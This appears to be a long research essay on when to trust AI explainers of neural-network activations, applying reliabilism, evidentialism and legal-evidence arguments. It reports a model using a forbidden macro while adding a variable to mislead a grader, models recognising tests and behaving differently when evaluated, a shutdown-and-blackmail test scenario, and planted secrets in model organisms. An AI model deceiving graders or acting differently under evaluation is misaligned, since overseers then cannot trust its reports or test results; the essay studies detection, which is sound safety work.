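# Trusting AI Explainers of Neural Networks: Track Records and Case-by-Case Evidence

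## AI explainers and the two grounds for trusting them

An AI explainer is an AI system that explains the internal workings of another neural network, called the target model. Researchers build explainers because modern neural networks perform far more computation than people can inspect by hand, and because the text a model writes does not always show what drove its behaviour. Most explainers answer in ordinary English, which is easy to read but hard to check because readers cannot themselves interpret the numbers it describes.

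People can have two grounds for believing an AI explainer's statement about a neural network. One is the explainer's track record of usually being right on cases where the answer is known. The other is evidence about the particular statement that someone other than the explainer can check. Researchers need to measure different things depending on which ground is used, and the ground also affects how far a company can rely on an explanation when deciding whether to release a model.

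### Activations, components and circuits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. The text passes through a stack of layers between input and output. At every layer, the network computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The activations hold the information the network has computed so far, such as that the text is in English or that a rhyme is due at the end of the line. Nothing in the list marks which numbers carry which information.

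The parts of the network that compute these numbers are its components. In language models the main types are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the numbers at one token. The units inside an MLP are called neurons. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. One much-studied task is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists the circuits that human researchers have described for this and similar tasks. In GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards, the circuit for the Mary sentence has 18 attention heads, which researchers sorted into six groups by role. A circuit in the larger LLaMA-7B that keeps track of which object is in which box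 has 64 heads. Each analysis typically took several people a lot of time, and each covers one narrow skill.

For years, the standard view was that people couldn't understand a network just by looking at its neurons, because most neurons have no single meaning. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. A 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks the field misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) in the newer model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The audits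 behind that figure are preliminary, and the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job.

Even if he is right, a network made entirely of legible parts could still be too large for anyone to read. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express each activation as a combination of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally stands for one concept. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice and have no bearing on safety.

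### Three kinds of explainer

The oldest and simplest explainers label single units. They take text passages that strongly activate one neuron or feature and produce a short description of what the passages have in common. Humans decide which data to collect, and a language model reads it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source pipeline of this kind, built because a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many to label by hand. Each label describes what a unit responds to in general. To learn anything about a particular conversation, someone still has to check which units were active in it and work out what the combination means.

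Other explainers turn activations directly into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which takes a single activation and returns a few short paragraphs describing what it contains. A partner model then reconstructs the activation from the text alone, and both models are trained to make the reconstruction more accurate. An activation oracle also takes a question, along with one or more activations, and returns an answer. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) demonstrated this on a model that gives hints about a secret word, such as "tree", in a guessing game and was trained never to state the word. The researchers ran the model on a prompt that did not contain the word, copied its activations into the oracle's input, and asked the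 oracle what the word was.

An explainer's answer is weaker evidence when the question itself suggests what to say. An oracle asked whether the target model represents the user as Russian can guess plausibly from the question alone, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted had no such cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this point in favour of their own method. It seems correct, but an NLA's user has to wait for the topic of interest to come up.

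Research agents go further and run experiments. The system that Haklay and colleagues built receives a task, 20 example prompts and a list of the components in a circuit of the model under study. Claude Opus 4.1 then studies each component in rounds. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and picks the next experiments. It can look at which earlier tokens an attention head draws on, or project an intermediate activation onto the studied model's output vocabulary. It can also replace a component's output with the component's output on a different prompt and measure how the studied model's answer changes. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component on average. Its output describes what the component does and briefly summarizes the evidence. Another researcher can rerun the experiments in that summary, whereas an oracle's one-sentence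 answer gives her nothing comparable to rerun.

### A report that the target model suspects a test

Before releasing a model, developers test it in simulated situations where it could do something harmful. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In a transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 declines to do so, and its written reasoning never mentions that the situation might be a test. However, the NLA explainer's explanations of its activations include the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". An auditor then has to decide whether to believe the explainer's output and conclude that the model suspects a test.

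"Suspects" here means that the network's internal state reflects recognition of a test, whether or not machines have beliefs in a richer sense. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) call this recognition unverbalised when it does not lead the model to write about it.

If the model held back because it recognised a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with a real Kyle. Written reasoning is a poor guide to how often models recognise tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked models after an interaction whether they had been in an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it spontaneously mentioned a test in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026)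 reports that NLA explanations showed signs that the model suspected a test in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

The example is hard, and useful, because there is no independent reading of how Opus 4.6 interpreted the situation, so nobody can look up the right answer.

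### How each ground would support the report

A track record is an explainer's measured rate of success on cases where the ground truth is known, ground truth being the right answer as established independently of the explainer. If the explainer is right in *k* of *n* such cases, its record is *k*/*n*. A defender of this ground, asked about the Kyle transcript, says that the explainer has been right at such-and-such a rate and that this report is one more output of the same process. (The corresponding view in philosophy, that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs, is process reliabilism.)

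The guessing game shows how researchers establish such a track record. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 target models, each with its own secret word, so they knew the right answer in every case. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. That is a clear improvement, but too low a success rate to justify believing any particular word the oracle names. The right answer is also less certain when it comes from human analysis. Published work describes one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, yet an agent that disagreed with the published label would have lost marks.

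For the Kyle report, the relevant track record covers claims about suspected testing, and Donnelly and colleagues built a way to measure it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. A model deliberately trained to have a known hidden trait is called a model organism. The sign's presence or absence is the correct answer for each prompt, and the explainers had to predict it from activations that the model computed before writing the sign. Across four benchmarks, the best activation-oracle readout reached a median AUC of 0.632. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen marked case above an unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one benchmark, the oracle was indistinguishable from guessing.

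This is a poor record for anyone who relies on an oracle's report of suspicion. Its relevance to Kyle is less clear, because the study did not include NLAs and the section sign mostly tracked exam-like cues such as multiple-choice formats. The sign did not track the cues about a request's intent that led the original model to remark on a possible test, and a staged blackmail plot looks closer to those cues.

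Case-by-case evidence bears on one particular explanation and can be checked by someone other than the explainer. Its defenders set the success rate aside and examine the transcript. They can rewrite the story so that it looks less staged and see whether the report of suspicion goes away. They can push the target model's activations away from the pattern associated with testing and see whether the model now behaves differently towards Kyle. They can also check whether an unrelated tool finds the same thing.

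Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran tests much like these. They compared evaluations with real use, shifted the activations in both directions, and rewrote prompts to be more realistic. The reports of suspicion became more or less frequent as predicted, although several of the differences from rewriting were within noise. These results are frequencies over many transcripts, and they show that the method responds to something connected with testing. They aren't case-by-case evidence about this one transcript. To check whether the report about it is correct, the auditor would have to make the changes to the Kyle scenario itself and see what happens. The results also aren't a track record in the strict sense, because no transcript came with a known answer. The same paper reports 97% agreement between two of its authors and the judge model, the language model that graded the explanations, but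 that figure measures agreement on whether an explanation's text mentions a test, not whether the explanation is true.

### Trusting the explainer, believing the explanation, using it

Trust in an explainer is a general attitude, while belief in an explanation is a judgment about one output, and a person can have either without the other. NLA explanations make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which anyone can check by reading the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the broad theme held up more often than claims about details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes. An auditor who follows that advice might accept that Opus 4.6 had registered something test-like about the Kyle scenario and still doubt the explanation's claim about manipulation.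 She can also believe a report from an explainer she generally distrusts if other evidence has confirmed it. The output itself gives her little help in telling good answers from bad. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an oracle's answer as a sentence of plain text with no sign of certainty.

Usefulness is also distinct from truth. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's real first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The explanations would have been useful even if half their sentences were wrong, because the researchers could confirm the problem in the training data. By contrast,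 a label for a feature that tracks commas can be correct without being useful to an auditor.

Some research now aims directly at usefulness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from fully reverse-engineering networks and towards solving particular safety problems. Anthropic's own test of NLAs as auditing tools also measured usefulness. An AI auditor with NLAs found a planted hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, against under 3% with other tools. Those percentages measure how often the auditor reached the right conclusion, not how many of the explanations it read along the way were true. The Kyle report only has to be worth following up to justify rerunning the test with a more convincing scenario, but it has to be true if the company wants to discount the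 test result because of it.

### Explainers in audits and monitoring

Companies already use these tools in decisions about real models. Anthropic applied NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a variable indicating that it had used none. The NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though the model wrote nothing to that effect. Anthropic says it tries to corroborate such findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. The running example also relates to a limitation listed in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

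The pressure to rely on explainers is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) notes in the December *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a decline in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect a model's activations directly. People auditing a single model have time to check individual explanations, but a monitor that runs during public use has to cover far more conversations than people can review, so a track record is the only ground for trusting most of its reports.

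## The arguments for a track record and for case-by-case evidence

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justification, have long asked whether a good track record is enough to justify a belief. Process reliabilists come closest to answering yes. Others require the believer to have evidence, and some require evidence about the particular case. Philosophers developed these positions by thinking about eyesight, court cases and mathematical proofs, and more recently about simulations and deep learning. Most did not have explainers of neural networks in mind, so applying their arguments to explainers takes extra steps.

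### Process reliabilism

The standard statement of the first position is *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979). Goldman tested rival principles against invented cases. One rival held that a belief is justified if the person's having it guarantees that it is true. Goldman's counterexample was Humperdink, whose fraudulent logic teacher taught him that any statement joining at least 40 alternatives with "or" is very probably true. Humperdink accepts such a statement because of this rule. One of the alternatives happens to be "I exist", so his belief cannot be false, but it is plainly unjustified because of how he came to hold it. Goldman concluded that justification depends on what causes a belief.

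The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets out the resulting theory in two principles. The first is that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. Perception and memory qualify, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. The required share of true beliefs is vague, but it should be well above 50% and can be below 100%. The second principle covers beliefs reached by inference. It requires that the reasoning be reliable when its premises are true and that the premises themselves be justified, since good reasoning from false premises can lead to false conclusions. An auditor who reads an explanation and then draws a conclusion about the target model needs both principles.

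The theory is externalist, which means that what justifies a belief can be something the believer is unaware of. Goldman left open whether people with justified beliefs know that they are justified or could argue for those beliefs. If an explainer is usually right, an auditor who believes its report about the Kyle transcript is justified, even if nobody has ever tested the explainer. On this view, the explainer's actual reliability justifies the belief, and a measured track record is only evidence of that reliability.

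This makes the theory hard to use for making decisions. *The Internalist Conception of Justification* points out that this kind of reliabilism assesses beliefs people already hold and gives no rule for choosing what to believe. A company deciding whether to believe the Kyle report has access only to measurements of the explainer's reliability, not to the true reliability itself.

A well-known objection to Goldman's theory also suggests that an observed track record matters. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think so. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Goldman's theory implies that this belief is justified, but BonJour thought it clearly was not. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls approved-list reliabilism, is that people judge a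 belief by whether its source is on their mental list of sources that have proved reliable, and clairvoyance is not on the list. This reply explains the intuition that Norman's belief is unjustified, but it does so by appealing to the observed record. An auditor with an excellent but untested explainer is in Norman's position, and she would be reckless to act on its explanations.

### Computational reliabilism

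Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. Computer simulations run through far more steps than anyone could follow or check. According to *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), if a simulation is reliable, a researcher is still justified in believing its result without surveying the steps. Unlike Goldman's theory, their computational reliabilism also requires that if she thinks a method for establishing reliability is sound, she can give reasons for thinking so.

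Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability. Verification and validation establish whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match observation. Robustness analysis looks for results that recur across models with different structures. The third source is the history of successful and failed implementations. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself. Each source must itself be reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is untrustworthy if its random-number generator doesn't produce random numbers. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

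*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extended the theory to machine learning, and the published version (Durán 2026) explicitly mentions deep neural networks. The sources have become "reliability indicators" of three types: technical performance, connection to established science, and the testing and debate through which communities accept or reject an algorithm. Durán insists that performance is not enough. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from non-criminals, with an accuracy he puts at about 95%. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify calling anyone a criminal, because nothing in the network connects faces with any theory or evidence about crime.

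For an explainer, the first type of indicator is mainly its success rate on target models with known answers. The second would require independent grounds for thinking that the states the explainer describes exist in the target model. The third would require other groups to repeat the tests and criticise them. The first type is not enough without the others, because an explainer could predict the section sign perfectly from exam-like formats alone and still miss a model's suspicion that a blackmail plot was staged, and its perfect score would then be like Wu and Zhang's 95%.

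Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that reliability depends on who reads the output. They describe a rescue robot whose screen shows "door, 100%". A novice takes this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits is more cautious, so the same display can lead one person to form beliefs reliably and another unreliably. Likewise, an auditor who reads NLA explanations for themes will be right more often than one who also accepts the details. The success rate a judge model assigns to the explanations therefore does not settle how often auditors who read them form true beliefs.

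### Duede's objection to past success

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Eamon Duede (2022) doubts that a success rate alone can justify relying on any deep learning model. Duede argues that the record of deep learning as a whole is no help, because nobody can count the failed attempts to train a useful model, and scientists don't judge a particular model by that record anyway. The record of a single model looks more promising. Developers test the finished model on data they set aside during training.

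But such a test only measures performance on data from the same source. Several models can do equally well on it and then behave very differently in use, a problem called underspecification. In many fields, extreme cases are also common and varied enough that even a large test set misses many of them. Researchers could examine how a conventional scientific model represents the world and work out where it will fail, but a deep network is too opaque for that.

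All of this also applies to explainers. Two activation oracles could answer questions about small target models with planted secrets equally well, but disagree about a frontier model, one of the most capable models of the day. Researchers could not easily look inside the oracles to see which had learned the right thing, because the oracles are neural networks too.

The argument nevertheless supports a narrower conclusion than Duede draws. If testers choose cases at random from the population in which people will use the explainer, they can estimate its success rate and compute the margin of error without understanding the explainer. But the success rate is not evidence that the population will stay the same. To rely on the record, people need a further reason to think that new cases resemble the old ones, and they often lack one when the target model is newly trained.

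Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, on grounds that philosophers have yet to describe properly, and he considers interpretability methods a promising source of those grounds. He also grants that a model's opacity makes no difference where people can verify its output independently. Case-by-case evidence would let an explainer's users verify its explanations in this way, so the explainer's opacity would not matter.

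### Rare errors with grave consequences

Another objection to reliabilism is that a single egregious error can be reason to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if it barely changes the success rate. Humphreys raised this objection in a 2020 talk, and *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) reports it and tries to answer it. Durán illustrates it with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance software included modules that had always worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the software tried to convert a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity to a 16-bit format too small to hold it, and the rocket was lost. The failure barely lowered the software's overall success rate because it had worked so many times before.

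Suppose an explainer describes 999 of 1,000 transcripts correctly, but describes the target model's sabotage of a safety test in the other one as a bug fix. The success rate is 99.9%, and the error doesn't make the explainer's next report any less likely to be true than that figure implies. The error does affect whether to act on reports without checking them. If a missed sabotage causes a loss *L*, and a check that would catch it uses resources worth *c*, then checking every report is worthwhile when 0.001 × *L* is greater than *c*, or when *L* is more than 1,000 times *c*. Humphreys is right that the frequency of errors does not settle how far to rely on a tool, but one serious error doesn't show that the tool is unreliable unless it also reveals a flaw that will produce more errors. Schmidt and Blatt would make the meaning of "reliable" depend on the stakes, which has much the same practical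 result.

Durán replies by sorting errors by cause. Some are random, and he treats these as bad luck that doesn't make the algorithm less reliable. Users can check whether an error is random by running the algorithm again under similar conditions to see if the error recurs. Other errors arise because conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition systems. He says users should then suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. If an error shows that the grounds for trust were mistaken, he says users should adopt better grounds.

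Sometimes nobody has thought of the relevant check. The program NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as misusing prescription drugs because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. For such cases, Durán wants experts to scrutinise the output and have the authority to override the earlier assessment. He concedes that his conditions will probably not cover every case. He also concedes that checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm, so he reserves this scrutiny for critical cases.

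Durán's remedies work better for algorithms whose failures are easy to see, because each remedy begins with an error that someone has noticed. A rocket breaks up in public and a wrongly flagged patient can complain, but an explainer that misdescribes a hidden state may leave no sign that anything went wrong. Rerunning is also of limited use, because an explainer set to give its single most probable answer will repeat every mistake exactly, so none of its errors will count as bad luck. Durán's last remedy, expert scrutiny of critical outputs, is itself case-by-case evidence. He thus defends relying on the track record for routine use but no longer treats it as sufficient where the stakes are highest, which seems right.

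### Evidentialism

Evidentialists reject Goldman's starting point. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who gave the view its best-known form in the 1980s, held that a person is justified in believing something if and only if the belief fits the evidence she has at the time. On their view, how often the process behind the belief succeeds matters only if she has evidence about that.

A standard argument for this view imagines people whose perceptions are all produced by a deceiving demon. Their experiences are exactly like ours, so their beliefs seem just as justified, although their perception is wholly unreliable. Now suppose that two auditors at different companies have the same explainer, test results and transcript. A faulty software update then corrupts the explainer at one company, and neither auditor could have known. An evidentialist regards their beliefs as equally justified, while a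 simple reliabilist counts only the belief based on the working explainer as justified. The evidentialist seems right about whether the auditors reasoned well. But good reasoning doesn't protect the company with the corrupted explainer, which has a strong interest in procedures that would detect the fault.

Evidentialists can accept track records as evidence. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, note that someone who rejects externalism can still accept a method's tested reliability as evidence for what it produces. She rejects reliability that nobody has tested. An evidentialist would therefore require the auditor to know the explainer's record and to consider all her other evidence. If an explanation names a Korean chronicle that is not in the input text, she should trust the rest of that explanation less, even if the explainer is good on average.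 A further argument is needed to show that evidence about the particular case is required, and the clearest one comes from law.

### Individualized evidence

Philosophers often introduce the problem with the gatecrasher, an example that goes back to L. Jonathan Cohen. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators but sold only 499 tickets, so 501 people got in without paying. The organisers sue John, knowing only that he was in the audience. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501. A civil court only requires a claim to be more probable than not, so the organisers ought to win. But they could then use the same evidence to win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

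A higher probability does not remove the discomfort. If the organisers had sold only 10 tickets, the probability against John would be 0.99, and the case would still seem to have nothing to do with him. Now go back to 499 tickets and add a witness who says she saw John climb the fence. Suppose that such witnesses are right 80% of the time, whether or not the person climbed. The probability that John did not pay is then

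(0.501 × 0.8) / (0.501 × 0.8 + 0.499 × 0.2) ≈ 0.80.

Many people would rather find against John on the witness's word, which gives a probability of 0.80, than on the ticket count, which gives 0.99, so the witness seems to add something other than a higher probability.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, proposed that the missing element is a causal connection. In her main example, a taxi causes an accident at night in a town where one company, Red Cab, operates six in ten of the taxis. That share gives a 0.6 probability that the taxi was Red Cab's, but it has no causal connection with the accident. If a witness says that the taxi looked red to him, its being red would explain why. Evidence of a possible cause also counts. If Red Cab's drivers had a drunken party that evening, the party would help explain why one of them crashed. Some statistics also have a causal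 connection. If a firm's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant.

Thomson thought it very hard to say why the causal connection should matter so much. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, her answer was that it provides a kind of guarantee that a verdict, if correct, is not correct just by luck.

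By this standard, an explainer's report may be more than a statistic, because it is computed from the activations on one particular transcript. If the target model's recognition of a test caused the explainer to write that the Kyle scenario seemed constructed, that sentence resembles the witness's statement, and the explainer's track record resembles information about how often such witnesses are right. A bare frequency, such as "This model suspects a test in 26% of such problems," is evidence about one transcript only in the way that the ticket count is evidence about John.

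But a good record does not guarantee the causal connection. If the target model suspects a test in 90 of 100 transcripts, an explainer that reports suspicion every time has a success rate of 90%, even though its reports do not depend on the activations. Its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing, which is a good reason to report AUC. Thomson's remark about the taxi illustrates a subtler failure. The victim's impression that she saw a taxi is evidence of a taxi, but not of a red one, because being red does not make a vehicle look more like a taxi. Similarly, the explainer might write about a constructed scenario merely because the activations carry the plot of the Kyle story, which would read as contrived to almost anyone. Its sentence would then be evidence about the story, not about how the target model interpreted it.

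So someone who accepted Thomson's argument would want reason to think that the suspicion itself, and not just the text of the prompt, produced the sentence. This seems a fair demand when an auditor wants to discount one test result. It is less compelling for a monitor that ranks thousands of conversations for review. A well-measured probability is enough there, because a needless review mostly wastes time, whereas a court that wrongly finds against John does him an injustice.

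### Proofs that other experts can check

Mathematicians apply a stricter standard still. One quick test for whether a large number is prime involves picking smaller numbers at random and doing a calculation with each. If the large number is not prime, at least three-quarters of the possible picks will reveal this, so its chance of passing 20 independent picks is at most (1/4)^20, less than one in a trillion. Human proofs contain mistakes far more often than that, yet mathematicians do not accept passing 20 picks as a proof.

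The philosopher Kenny Easwaran defended them in 2009 by pointing to transferability, the property that lets other experts convince themselves from a proof alone. A list of 20 picks lacks this property because readers have to take the author's word that she chose them at random and did not search for 20 that would let the number pass.

Duede gives the related example of a physicist who cannot follow a proof but may believe the theorem because the mathematician is respected and the paper passed peer review. Duede thinks these are good reasons only if the proof is sound, and that the mathematician's reputation could never replace the proof. An explainer's track record is the same kind of reputation.

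An activation oracle's one-sentence answer is not transferable. A research agent's repeatable experiments are more so, but the problem of the 20 picks can still arise. An agent that ran 14 experiments on a component and described only the four that supported its hypothesis would be like an author who chose her numbers after seeing the results. Under Easwaran's standard, the agent would therefore have to provide the full log of experiments, including the failures, in a form that other researchers can rerun.

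Most empirical science would fail this standard, since readers of a laboratory's paper usually trust that the measurements took place as described. Requiring it of every explanation would therefore be unreasonable, but it is feasible for the few on which a release decision depends. It has a large advantage there, because experts who have checked the evidence themselves no longer need the explainer's record to judge whether the explanation is true. They use the record only to decide which explanations are worth checking.

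### Thermometers and laboratory tests

Reliabilists can reply that all these demands are excessive, because people rightly believe an instrument's readings without separate evidence for each one. Nobody verifies a thermometer every time they read it, and a doctor does not repeat the chemistry behind a blood test. David Armstrong, an early reliabilist, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Users also do not need to know how an instrument works. Duede notes that alchemists tested acidity with litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH, and that Galileo kept improving his telescopes although the optics of his time could not explain them.

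Duede thinks that the comparison fails for deep learning. Mercury always expands at the same rate when heated, so a physical process connects the reading with the temperature, whereas a deep network's output depends on a function it has learned. Only half of this objection applies to explainers. An explainer's input is the activation it describes, so its description has a direct causal connection to that activation. But training, rather than anything like a law, connects activations with English sentences, and that connection may hold for one topic and fail for another.

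The comparison with a thermometer is weaker because the answers take a different form. A thermometer answers the same question every time on a single scale, so someone can check it at two known temperatures and rely on the steady expansion of mercury for those in between. An NLA explanation may contain half a dozen claims about the language of a text, its subject and what the model is about to do, and nobody chose those questions in advance. A claim about manipulation doesn't lie on a scale between two claims that testers have already checked, so they can't infer its accuracy in the same way. A slightly faulty thermometer is also usually wrong by only a degree or two, while a fluent explanation can be right about the theme and completely wrong about the detail that matters.

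The analogy works much better if users fix the question and the possible answers. An oracle that outputs only yes or no to "Does the model represent this as a test?" is like a laboratory test, and researchers can measure its false positives and false negatives. They can make free text easier to test in this way by splitting it into separate claims and keeping a record for each type of claim. Someone then has to decide which type a new claim belongs to, and different choices can give the same explainer different success rates. Buijsman (2024) discusses this problem for AI algorithms generally in *Over what range should reliabilists measure reliability?*

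Medical practice also gives reliabilists less support than the analogy suggests. Doctors believe routine results without further evidence, but they often confirm a positive screening result by another method before starting a dangerous treatment. Laboratories also check their machines regularly by running samples with known contents, just as one can check a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water. Checking an explainer this way requires target models whose internal states someone already knows, and those are much harder to obtain.

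## How a track record is built from cases with known answers

Researchers test explainers on models for which some internal facts are already known, because they can't simply look up such facts in an ordinary model. They train a secret or a hidden objective into a model, build a network from a program they already understand, or reuse circuits that other people have explained. The resulting success rates are hard to compare, because an explainer may get credit for a single word in one test and for a whole investigation in another. Each rate also needs a baseline, which is how often someone would be right by guessing without looking inside the network. That baseline can be 5% in one test and more than 60% in another, and published results don't always include it.

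### Planted secrets

Karvonen and colleagues make an activation oracle by training a copy of the target model on about a million questions whose answers come from text or existing labels. In 600,000 of them, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of web text or chat and must produce the words just before or after it. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions based on existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. The remaining 64,000 are about instructions the target model received before a conversation, such as to talk like a pirate. Training takes about ten hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

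Each question to the oracle contains a placeholder for every activation it is about. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the target model's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at that placeholder, giving

*h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖.

The double bars stand for a vector's length, so the formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*. The same oracle can then read activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment.

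Testers could give the oracle new questions of the same kinds, but a good score would be ambiguous, because the oracle might reconstruct the input text from the activations and then answer as any reader of that text would. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, say that this problem, called text inversion, makes oracles hard to evaluate. A planted secret largely avoids it, because the secret is trained into the target model's weights and kept out of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles had also not been trained on activations from a model with a planted secret.

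In the secret-word test, the target models were 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B. The researchers first demanded the word from each copy, which refused to give it, and then asked the oracle. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* supplies a baseline for both rates. Without the activations, the oracle's input is identical for all 20 words, so no method could be right more than one time in 20 (5%). The earlier tool therefore did no better than always naming the same word from the list, while the oracle must have read something from the activations.

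The hidden-constraint test used Llama-3.3-70B, trained to follow encoded instructions in its prompt and never reveal them. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The gain is small, and text inversion might account for part of both scores, since the prompt contains the instruction in encoded form. In a third test, each target model had learned to treat every user as a man or every user as a woman, and to deny knowing which. The oracle got about 97% right, compared with 50% for guessing. On two of the three tasks, the oracle also matched or beat the best black-box methods, which only converse with the target model. In the most successful of those methods, the researchers had the model continue a user message that began "The secret is...".

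These rates depend on choices the testers could make because they knew the answers. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand and kept the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts. They also compared different ways of choosing activations. An oracle trained only on the questions about instructions found the secret word 4.4% of the time when given activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when given only the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. On the other tasks, the whole prompt usually worked better. An auditor with the Kyle transcript has no answer key to help her find the best token, so she should expect to do worse than a tester who tuned the settings.

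For the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained themselves, simple rewordings of a question also moved the scores by about ten points in either direction. Donnelly and colleagues guarded against the effect of word order when they asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They asked the question with the two words in each order, measured how strongly the oracle favoured one word over the other each time, and averaged the results.

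An oracle may also give a wrong answer because the activations it receives lack the information. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues trained target models on the biographies of 100 fictional people, gave them only a person's name, and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. However, the open target models had not learned the facts robustly. They answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, which is close to guessing, so the facts may not have been in the activations that the oracle received. Researchers who plant a secret know what they trained the model on, but not exactly what a given activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026)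 describes the opposite problem, in which oracles have blind spots for particular concepts that the activations do contain.

A vague free-text answer can also match the right answer by luck. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested for this because its judge model passed any description with enough signal about the right topic. The researchers applied the judge for one planted trait to descriptions of models with a different trait. At one layer, at most 2.7% to 6.4% of these descriptions passed, depending on the pair of traits, and at a later layer none did. Any test that scores free text could include this control with little extra work.

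### Planted objectives

Unlike a tester looking for a single fact such as a secret word, an auditor investigating a new model usually doesn't know what to ask for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective, which an AI auditor had to discover without knowing what kind of thing it was looking for.

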